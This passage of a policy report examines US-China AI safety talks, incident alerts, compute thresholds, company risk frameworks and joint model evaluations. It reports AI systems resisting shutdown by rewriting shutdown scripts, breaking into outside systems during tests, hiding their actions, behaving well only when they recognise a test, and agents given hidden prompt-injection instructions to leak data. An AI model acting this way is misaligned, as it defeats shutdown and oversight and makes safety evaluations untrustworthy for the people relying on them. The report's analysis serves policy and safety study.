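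Events in 2026 show that it is often unclear which incidents the two governments should report to each other. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without authorisation. Neither China nor the United States was the victim, so it is unclear whether Beijing should have heard about it. Bessent has complained about "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If an American criminal runs a Chinese open-weight model on a server in Texas, Beijing probably knows nothing about it. A rule that each country reports on its own models would leave such cases to the government least able to see them. For open-weight models, it would work better if the country where the harm occurs reported the incident.

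The two governments also haven't settled who would send and receive the alerts. The Treasury has led the talks for the United States, although it doesn't test models or defend networks. According to the Huxiu commentary, China had not clearly accepted responsibility for its end of the line. The commentary also describes what may be the hardest dispute, over who decides whether an event threatens national security seriously enough to report. China insists on reciprocity and doesn't want Washington to set the standard alone.

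The third gap concerns how the receiving government would reply. EconoTimes found no public details about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The receiving government might only confirm that it had read the message, or it might have to answer questions, preserve evidence or delay retaliation for a day. Even a working line can fail if there is no expected reply. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

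Several specialists have suggested how to make a channel more dependable. A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and proposes narrower steps, including a channel for incidents, talks on terminology, and exercises in which both governments work through an imagined crisis, together or in parallel. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular talks before the first emergency. The collapse of the Geneva channel suggests that a channel should also belong to offices that outlast a change of president. The exercises seem the most useful of these ideas now, because officials deciding whether to report an imaginary break-in would quickly discover where their definitions differ.

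### Alerts that mislead

The same scholar warns that one country could misread another's malfunctioning AI as a deliberate attack. An alert is supposed to prevent this, but its value depends on how often an attacker would send a false one.

Suppose a Chinese power company finds an American AI agent in its network, and Beijing initially puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 40%. Beijing believes that Washington would send an alert after an accident nine times in ten, and would send a false alert to disguise a real attack one time in ten. If an alert arrives, Beijing should lower its estimate to about 7%. If Beijing believes Washington would send a false alert as readily as a true one, its estimate should stay at 40%.

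If no alert arrives, Beijing should also update its estimate that the incident was deliberate, raising it to about 86% on the first set of assumptions. But Washington can report only what it knows, and the company that built the agent may not have noticed the accident or may not have told anyone. If Washington reports only half of such accidents, the correct estimate is about 55%. A channel could therefore make an innocent government look guilty when its companies have not told it about an accident. Requiring companies to report quickly to their own government would reduce this danger, and so would giving the victim a right to ask first.

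Alerts can also give away secrets. A message detailed enough to be useful might reveal which company had lost control of its model and which weakness the model had used, and the recipient could exploit that weakness before anyone fixed it. A vague message is safer to send but harder to believe. Because of this trade-off between transparency and security, governments would more easily accept a rule requiring only the time, the kind of system and the affected network than one requiring a full technical report. A government might also send minor alerts to see how fast the other side reacts.

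### Why chips stayed off the table

According to the Huxiu commentary, Greer said before the September summit that American controls on chip exports to China were not up for discussion. The trade bodies the two presidents created in May do not cover them either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* reports that the new Board of Trade deals with "non-sensitive goods", which excludes advanced chips, AI and export controls.

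On 16 November, while the safety talks continued and three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence. The restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal could still strain the truce, according to analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

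Leaving chips out of the talks makes a small agreement easier, because the two governments can warn each other about a runaway agent without first settling their biggest technology dispute. It makes a larger agreement harder, because chips are the main thing Washington has that Beijing wants. Suppose that under a rule against dangerous open-weight models, China would lose 10 units of value and gain 6, while the United States would gain 9. China would refuse. If better chips are worth 8 units to China and the United States loses 5 units of security by selling them, combining the rule with chip sales would leave each country 4 units better off. This deal would fail if the security loss exceeded 9 units, and the administration's behaviour suggests that it considers the loss very large.

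Offering chips may also give Washington less leverage than it once would have. Bessent noted a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200 as Chinese companies try to build their own chips. If Beijing is willing to pass up the chips it can already buy, Washington would have to offer better ones, the concession it least wants to make, in return for a limit on models.

American officials also suspect China of getting around the controls. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He said Nvidia had complied with the controls.

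These accusations make it harder to persuade Washington to trust a promise from Beijing, since a government that can't or won't stop its companies from copying models may not stop them from crossing a threshold either. But distillation also weakens the American objection that a pause would let China catch up. To the extent that Chinese companies advance by copying American models, a pause by the American companies would slow them too, and the American lead would shrink more slowly than the measured gap implies. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of China's progress depends on copying.

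The talks have continued despite these disputes so far. China sent He Lifeng to New York twelve days after the copying accusation, and Xi met Trump three days after the new chip restrictions. This is some evidence that both governments want to keep safety separate from competition. That separation may not last, since China suspended nuclear arms-control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

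### Does a lead help?

The American government says it can talk to China because it is ahead. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China rejects this premise, and its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said after the Washington summit that a fair relationship means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

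The nuclear record mostly supports the opposing view, that rivals make deals more easily when they are roughly equal. The Baruch Plan failed when only the United States had the bomb, the Americans and Soviets limited their missiles after the Soviets caught up, and China still refuses to join nuclear limits because its arsenal is much smaller. The Washington Naval Treaty is the main exception, but Japan got something in return for accepting a lower ratio.

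A lead does make talks easier, because a government that is ahead can agree to an incident channel without worrying that it will lose the race as a result. But a lead makes limits harder to agree on, because the leader has more to lose by stopping. In September Trump agreed to the alert system, but during the same visit he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The American claim therefore holds up for a hotline but looks doubtful for a threshold that would restrain American companies. A lead also provides little defence in the pathogen case. Better American models may help to develop treatments, but they can't stop a Chinese open-weight model from helping somebody make a pathogen in a garage.

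### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a real case that can be used to test the idea of an incident channel. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government before publishing the statement. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption.

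Britain knew more about the discovery than the public did. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that the Americans had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. There is no known public report that anyone told Beijing, though a private warning might not become public for years.

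An incident threshold based only on accidents would not have covered the discovery, because nobody was hurt, no system malfunctioned and no country could have mistaken it for an attack. Yet the discovery was arguably more important to China than the break-in at Hugging Face, because Chinese banks and ministries may rely on the same algorithms. A threshold that also covered new capabilities would have required a warning.

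Washington had strong reasons not to send Beijing a detailed warning. The method would have let Chinese intelligence services read messages that were still unprotected, and American intelligence services may want to use it themselves. A bare warning to replace certain algorithms would have carried less risk, but Chinese mathematicians could still have learned where to look from the algorithms' names. Once the companies had published their statement, Beijing had the same information as the public.

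Chinese laboratories are only months behind, so one of them may find the same weaknesses in 2027, perhaps with a model whose weights it intends to publish. American officials would badly want a warning before the release, but they would have a weak claim to one if the United States had kept its own discovery from China.

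## Existing laws and company frameworks compared

The talks between Washington and Beijing have produced no risk threshold, but governments and companies have been writing their own. If American and Chinese rules set the same threshold with the same consequence for crossing it, the two countries would reach the fourth rung of the ladder, matching national rules, without signing an agreement. So far the rules mostly cover the same dangers, but they differ much more on what should happen when a model becomes dangerous, and most let the developer decide when it has.

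### The laws side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or a Commission decision | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce severe risks, report incidents | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a report on each new model, report incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework | Developer sets the danger line, attorney general enforces |
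| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Much the same, but incident reports within 72 hours | Developer sets the danger line, Department of Financial Services makes detailed rules |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ FLOP | Manage risks over the system's life and report to the ministry | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| US federal arrangements | No published number | Give the government access up to 30 days before release (voluntary) | Executive branch, case by case |
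| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | A public service that could sway opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and filing | Cyberspace Administration |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Risk grade based on use, level of intelligence and scale | Recommended safeguards (not binding) | Developers, with regulators using it as a yardstick |

These laws use compute only as a first filter, so somebody still has to decide when a model is dangerous. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large developers to publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in their internal use of models. The framework must include capability thresholds, but the developer chooses them. The EU's voluntary code of practice works similarly. It names four dangers (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control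 and harmful manipulation) and asks each company to define how much risk it will accept.

Unlike the American states, the European Commission can use *Article 51* of the EU AI Act to put a model in the stricter category even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, provided its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The 10²⁶ threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report training runs above that size. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, leaving the federal government without a compute threshold. California, New York and South Korea still adopted the same number without negotiating a shared threshold, and South Korean officials cited the American standard.

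South Korea's figure, set out in Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), has applied since January 2026. Yoo's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025) reports that the ministry refused to suspend the law's duties but temporarily suspended fines.

China has no single AI law and instead adds AI provisions to existing legislation, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, publishes the safety framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The 2025 version had five grades, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Because use counts towards the grade, a small model that runs a power grid can rank above a large one that writes advertisements, which is impossible under a compute threshold. The law professor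 Wen Yuheng told the Chinese news programme *News 1+1* that the framework isn't mandatory but gives regulators a standard to measure companies against.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also lists export controls by "certain countries" among the safety risks, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. American officials regard the same controls as a safety measure. If Beijing based its negotiating position on this document, chips would be part of the discussion from the start.

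### One model under two thresholds

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sells it in Paris, Los Angeles and Seoul. Because this is three times the EU threshold, the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross it, and must meet the duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as INNOQ's *Classification of GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* explains. Those duties are to run adversarial tests, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The company may also contest the classification.

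The same model used 30% of the compute that triggers California's SB 53 or South Korea's duties for high-performance AI, so neither applies. California's threshold also includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so SB 53 would apply if the company used more than another 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to improve the model.

Efficiency gains make both thresholds less effective over time. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP this year will need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. The compute required would fall below the 10²⁶ threshold almost immediately and below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold after a little over two years. A competitor could match the company's own model only a year later with 10²⁵ FLOP, and would avoid the EU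 presumption because it applies only above that figure.

Legislators could divide the threshold by three every year. But a threshold of 3.7 × 10²⁴ would also cover models from less efficient developers that lacked the dangerous ability, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that evaluators could be overwhelmed by large but harmless models. The EU can adjust its threshold quickly because Article 51(3), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets the Commission amend the figure without a new law. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

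Distillation weakens compute thresholds further. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists distillation, efficiency and reinforcement learning among the developments that undermine the EU's threshold. To address this, the Commission's guidelines also count the original model's compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A small model that took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to distil from a company's 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP model would count as 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and remain covered. This helps when a company distils its own model, but if a rival has secretly copied the model, as American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing, the regulator must first discover the copying.

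### American and Chinese frameworks, danger by danger

Company frameworks come closer to defining the danger itself. OpenAI and Anthropic published the first ones in late 2023. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* as a model for Chinese developers, and they have since issued version 2.0. The framework sets yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards, and red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes.

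The resemblance to American policies comes partly from borrowing. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed the yellow line to "complement and extend" policies such as Anthropic's. Chinese and American experts therefore didn't arrive at the same scheme independently, but a common vocabulary is still useful to negotiators.

The frameworks' wording is most similar on biology. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has a "High" threshold for models that give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 refers to helping people with "basic technical backgrounds" make and use such weapons. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes one of the Shanghai framework's biological red lines as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". All three would cover a model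 that guides a novice through making a pathogen. None specifies how much help is too much, which the Seoul ministers also left undefined.

The required responses differ. An American company whose model crosses the novice threshold may still release it with strong enough safeguards. Crossing a Shanghai red line can lead to restrictions on release or further development. For a hosted model, the difference may be smaller in practice, because a red line refers to an outcome that good safeguards might prevent. The difference remains for an open-weight model, since users can remove the safeguards.

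Both countries have already faced this problem. In 2025 three leading American developers added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help with biological weapons. That July, Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) likewise couldn't rule out that most of the models it tested had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. But the American companies were testing their own models and could act on the results, whereas the laboratory was mostly testing other developers' models.

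OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks is a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and the Shanghai framework has a red line for cyber offence. The laboratory found no model over the yellow line in 2025. The main difference in responding to cyber misuse is that a company can ban an abusive user or take a model offline while it hosts the model, but not once it has published the weights.

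In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower capability level than a closed one. They also want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most capability a well-funded attacker could get out of it through further training. The framework comes from Concordia AI and Z.AI, formerly called Zhipu. Z.AI makes the GLM models, including the one that refused none of SaferAI's dangerous tasks. For GLM-5.3, Z.AI let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

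Encouragingly, a Chinese open-weight developer has endorsed a rule that would restrict Chinese open-weight developers most. But the rule also shows that a shared threshold might need two figures, with the lower one for open weights. Tse and colleagues add that the same capability may be tolerable in a society with good defences but not in one without them. That makes sense for a hosted service, but an open-weight model reaches every country at once, so somebody would have to decide which country's defences to base the threshold on.

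Loss of control is harder to turn into a test. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 applies when the company cannot rule out a model "significantly undermining human control". The Shanghai framework also sets red lines for loss of control, and TC260 describes models that disabled their own shutdown scripts or broke into outside systems to improve their test scores. In November 2026 Concordia AI published the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek had commissioned but could not edit or veto. The model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Neither figure can show whether the model is too dangerous unless someone has set a maximum acceptable rate in advance.

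The widest gap is on AI research. OpenAI has a threshold for a model as useful to each of its researchers as a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Anthropic's 2025 policy has one for a model that could "fully automate the work" of an entry-level researcher at the company. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested for "uncontrolled AI R&D" in 2025 and found that no model crossed the yellow line. But Tse and colleagues list the domains with red lines in version 2.0 as cyber offence, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control, with no separate entry for AI research. TC260's preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself and might outrun human control, but Chinese officials have not published a threshold for this danger.

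### DeepSeek's moving threshold

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published its own policy, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU's code covers nearly the same four dangers, and the policy's title uses the Act's term, "systemic risk". European law may partly explain these similarities, since it applies to any company that offers a model in the EU.

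DeepSeek's AI risk management policy has three tiers, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). An L1 model is weaker in a given domain than the best existing open-weight model, and DeepSeek can publish its weights after an ordinary safety assessment. L2 models match or beat the best open-weight model but not the frontier, and L3 models match the frontier. An internal ethics committee must approve the release of L2 and L3 weights, and an L3 model must also have a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* ("DeepSeek publishes AI risk management policy"; Liu, 2026) reports that before publishing any model, DeepSeek tests it without the safeguards of its online service.

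The tiers depend on what other companies have released, so their boundaries change over time. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a biology test and the best closed one scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 65 is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. Once it is public, another developer with the same rule can treat a model that scores 64 as L1. If a model needs a score of at least 62 to guide a novice, the second model is dangerous but gets only the ordinary assessment.

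DeepSeek's approach is defensible, since a second public model with the same abilities adds little risk. Tse and colleagues accept this but warn that small increases in risk over many releases can add up to a large one.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar weakness because it lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Under policies like these, one careless developer can lead the others to lower their standards, so private rules reproduce the stag hunt.

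### Washington acts without a published threshold

The US government has shown that it can stop a model quickly. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. A June executive order had asked for a "voluntary framework" for access before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

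Nobody outside the government can tell what threshold the Anthropic models had crossed, if there was one. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing in November to release information about its testing framework. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, so officials may have worried more about Chinese access than about a catastrophe. Without seeing the rule, Beijing can't adopt a matching one or know whether Washington would expect it to stop a similar Chinese model.

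Secrecy helps the government in some ways, since a published threshold would reveal what American officials can detect and let companies stop just short of it. But secrecy is a poor basis for a shared threshold. The EU has a comparable power, since the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but it must follow a procedure set out in law.

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump on 29 September. The accord adds oversight but has not yet produced a public danger threshold. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Auditors can then check each company against its own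 framework, but not against a common threshold.

Some Americans want to fill this gap. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, says the country has no common way to identify when a model becomes dangerous. It would give federal agencies six months to publish hazard levels modelled on those for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models and legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities. If the United States published hazard levels, the Chinese government could compare them with its own red lines.

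### Whether matching rules can replace a treaty

Matching rules have some advantages over a treaty because they need no Senate vote or inspectors, and companies can update them as fast as the technology changes. The Missile Technology Control Regime has worked this way since 1987, though imperfectly. Companies also sometimes follow their own rules even when this slows their work. Liu reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January.

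Whoever wrote these rules can rewrite them, and several have already become looser. New York's original RAISE Act defined large developers partly by how much they spent on compute. The final version instead uses revenue above $500 million and cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company that spent $150 million on training but had revenue of only $300 million would have faced the full set of duties under the original law, but now faces only the lighter ones.

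The original law also covered some distilled models and barred large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The California text that replaced much of it has no such ban, so New York dropped the closest thing to a legal red line in any of these American laws before it took effect. Even the weaker state laws may face federal challenges, because a December 2025 executive order told federal agencies to challenge those that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

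Companies have loosened their rules too. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short, arguing that if one careful company paused, less careful ones could take the lead. Anthropic later decided to delay a training run, which shows that a company may hold back without a promise, but a rival government would find it hard to rely on this.

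Even a moderate chance that companies will loosen their red lines can make it unwise for a rival state to hold to a limit. In the worked game, a state facing a loss of 250 units should hold to a limit only if it is at least 70% confident that its rival will. Suppose Washington is certain that Chinese companies are keeping their red lines now but sees a 20% chance each year that they will drop them. Its confidence falls to 80% after one year and 64% after two, which is below the 70% threshold.

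A treaty wouldn't remove this risk, since the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. But leaving a treaty is public and usually requires notice, which gives the other members time to respond. A company can change its framework overnight. California requires a large developer to publish any important change and the reasons for it, but allows up to 30 days after the change to do so. If the United States and China each required their companies to announce a looser threshold several months before using it, the rules would stay national and each rival would get some of the warning that a treaty provides. This would be a much smaller step than agreeing on the threshold itself, and neither government would have to let in inspectors.

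## Measurement trials and whether two governments would get the same result

Even identical rules in Washington and Beijing would be of little use if the two governments tested the same model and reached different verdicts. Allied institutes have compared their tests since 2024 and have sometimes got clearly different scores for the same model. Some of the differences came from software faults and others from choices that each institute could defend.

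### From a test to a verdict

Suppose a model crosses the threshold if it gives novices real help towards making a pathogen. Testers can't let anyone try that, so they choose safer tasks that need similar skills, such as growing a harmless microbe. They decide which tools the model may use, how to instruct it and how much effort to put into elicitation (drawing out its full ability). They also need a human baseline, which is how well people do without the model. If the volunteers already know some biology and have a good search engine, the model's help will look smaller. Officials then have to decide how much help crosses the threshold.

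Suppose 30 novices work with the model and 30 without it, and nine succeed in the first group and three in the second. The model seems to have raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the margin of error is about 20 points either way. If the cut-off is 15 points, a government that restricts models only on clear evidence of danger will allow this one, while a government that wants clear evidence of safety will restrict it, even though both have read the data correctly. The United States faced a similar choice when it decided how far to correct its estimates of Soviet nuclear tests.

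If each government runs its own trial, chance can also make their results differ. Suppose the true effect is 20 points, each group has 30 people, and each government compares its best estimate with the cut-off. Each will find the model above the cut-off about 69% of the time, so the two will agree in only 57% of cases. With 300 people in each group, they would agree in 89%.

Results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. A model that solves a task in 30% of single attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 97% of the time. The ten-attempt figure may be the better guide to the risk of a cyberattack, because an attacker can see when a break-in has worked and can keep trying. The single-attempt figure may be the better guide when a novice is growing a pathogen, because the novice may not be able to tell a good culture from a bad one.

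### When allied institutes tested together

Governments compare tests mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the group started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name and mandate after a December 2025 meeting in San Diego. The network has published three joint exercises.

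The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) ran the first trial in October and November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested the open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B. On school mathematics problems, the Americans measured 96.4% accuracy, the British 94.8% and the Singaporeans 89.9%, although all three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. They shared their code, read each other's transcripts and found that the scores differed because they had set different limits on answer length and used different software to extract the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

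On a reading test, the American institute scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3, and debugging couldn't close the gap. The Americans had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining their instructions, while the other two used basic ones. If 80 had been a danger threshold, the model would have crossed it in the American test but not in the other two. To prevent this, governments have to agree in advance how much effort to put into getting a model's best performance, and each has a motive to try harder with a rival's models than with its own.

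In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list the United States as a participant. The United States, which has the most frontier developers, is also missing from the third exercise, so it has taken part only in the pilot.

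The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes about 1,500 tasks in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were requests for help with fraud. Others were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file, such as one to send private data to a stranger. The two agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks. In their best languages, one reached about 57% and the other about 35%.

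The testers' definition of safe behavior was partly a convention. If an agent noticed the hidden instruction and refused the whole task, they marked it as a failure, because they expected it to ignore the instruction and finish the harmless part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists these rules. A more cautious government might count the same refusal as a success.

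The grading was also unreliable. Two other language models judged the agents' behaviour, and they disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases, usually because they were too lenient. The humans could see the models' verdicts before giving their own, so independent graders might have disagreed with the models more often. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) points out that the automated judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

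For the cybersecurity part, the British, Australian and EU institutes gave two open-weight models sets of hacking puzzles and varied the settings. On the easier set, one model solved 57% of the puzzles in some attempts but not others, and the other model did so for 49%. Faults in the test environment affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so a careless tester could have underestimated the models. Raising the setting that controls randomness cut one model's average score by 39%. The two official accounts disagree about which model was sensitive to this setting, with Seah and colleagues naming Model E and the British summary naming Model F.

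A joint result can also rest on fewer independent measurements than there are participants. Adan and colleagues coded each institute's role and found that the leading institutes ran the models in every exercise, while Canada and Kenya have no documented runs of their own. That division of work suits allies, but Washington and Beijing would each insist on running the tests themselves. This would be slower but would give better evidence that the result can be reproduced.

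In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers how to choose tests, which settings make results comparable, and how to improve elicitation. The guidance is not binding, but it is public, so Chinese testers could follow it without joining the network.

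### American and Chinese assessments of the same models

DeepSeek V4 Pro comes closest to being a model that both countries have assessed. CAISI's test in April 2026 measured how far its abilities lagged behind those of American models, while Concordia AI's assessment in November measured how often a later version misbehaved, for example by trying to rewrite its shutdown script.

These results can't confirm or contradict each other, because a lag in months can't be converted into a rate of misbehaviour. Concordia is a private organisation, so its findings don't commit the Chinese government to anything.

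The two countries' findings look more alike on biology, where American developers and Shanghai AI Laboratory both reported in 2025 that they couldn't rule out models giving dangerous help. But they used different tests on mostly different models, and "couldn't rule out" could mean anything from a slight danger to a grave one.

The two governments could make a proper comparison using an open-weight model, without anyone crossing a border. Each could download the same file, run the same tasks with the same settings and share its logs with the other. They could do this within weeks for mathematics or simple hacking puzzles.

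For pathogens, the two governments would have to share the test questions, which may themselves be dangerous. The tests that rivals can share most easily therefore reveal the least about the risk. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be open about their methods but withhold sensitive data on biological, chemical and cyber risks, partly to prevent misuse and partly because developers could train their models on the questions.

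One way around this is to compare models instead of scores. The two governments could name an open-weight model as a reference and agree that any model clearly better than it at biology crosses the threshold. Each would then run its own secret test on both models. An American test might score the reference at 40 and the new model at 55, while a Chinese test might score them at 62 and 71, and both governments would conclude that the new model crosses the threshold. This works only if the two tests measure similar skills and the reference model is close to the point where the danger begins.

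### When the model notices the test

Two governments could get the same score and both be wrong. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio, warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and that test results before release don't reliably predict what happens afterwards. The UN panel later found that agents sometimes hide what they have done, which is another reason matching scores could be wrong.

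A model's ability to recognise tests also makes results harder to compare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of real situations but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 75% of one government's tests and 25% of the other's, the first will measure a rate of 5% and the second 15%. With a limit of 10%, the first government, whose tests are less realistic, would approve the model and the second would reject it.

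More realistic tests are riskier to run. In the third joint exercise, the testers gave the agents simulated tools so that they couldn't cause harm outside the test, and accepted that this made the tests less realistic. Companies have tested agents with real internet access, and some of those agents have broken into other people's systems. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test.

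### Ten incidents and eight criteria

An incident threshold avoids some of these problems because it applies to something that has already happened, but governments still have to classify the event in the same way. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested their own eight criteria on ten incidents in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Their procedure first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the case is out of scope, for example because it is military. It requires immediate escalation to other governments if AI helped with weapons of mass destruction, a model's weights were stolen or the developer lost control of the model. In other cases, the decision depends on patterns, severity, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses.

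The criteria led to escalation in five cases and a milder alert in two. The team discarded the other three. One of these, an alleged plot in India to use ricin, a poison, was the case most like the garage pathogen. The team dropped it at the first step because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, though a chat log would have changed the result. Requiring that confirmation is a weakness, because a warning is most useful early, when police may not yet know whether a chatbot helped.

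Another discarded case, the Israeli army's reported use of AI to pick targets, fell under the military exclusion. This exclusion leaves a serious gap for two military rivals, because it would probably also cover the false chatbot report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese cargo ship.

Gomez and colleagues found larger gaps in existing law. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require confirmed harm before an incident counts, so under SB 53 the theft of a dangerous model's weights counts only once it has led to death, injury or property damage. Neither law adds up many small incidents with a common cause. Better wording would still miss some incidents. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems.

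Ten cases is a small sample, and the team that wrote the criteria also chose and classified the cases. Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might have judged them differently. American and Chinese officials have not yet classified the same list separately, though doing so would take few resources and no secret information.

### The Australian break-in

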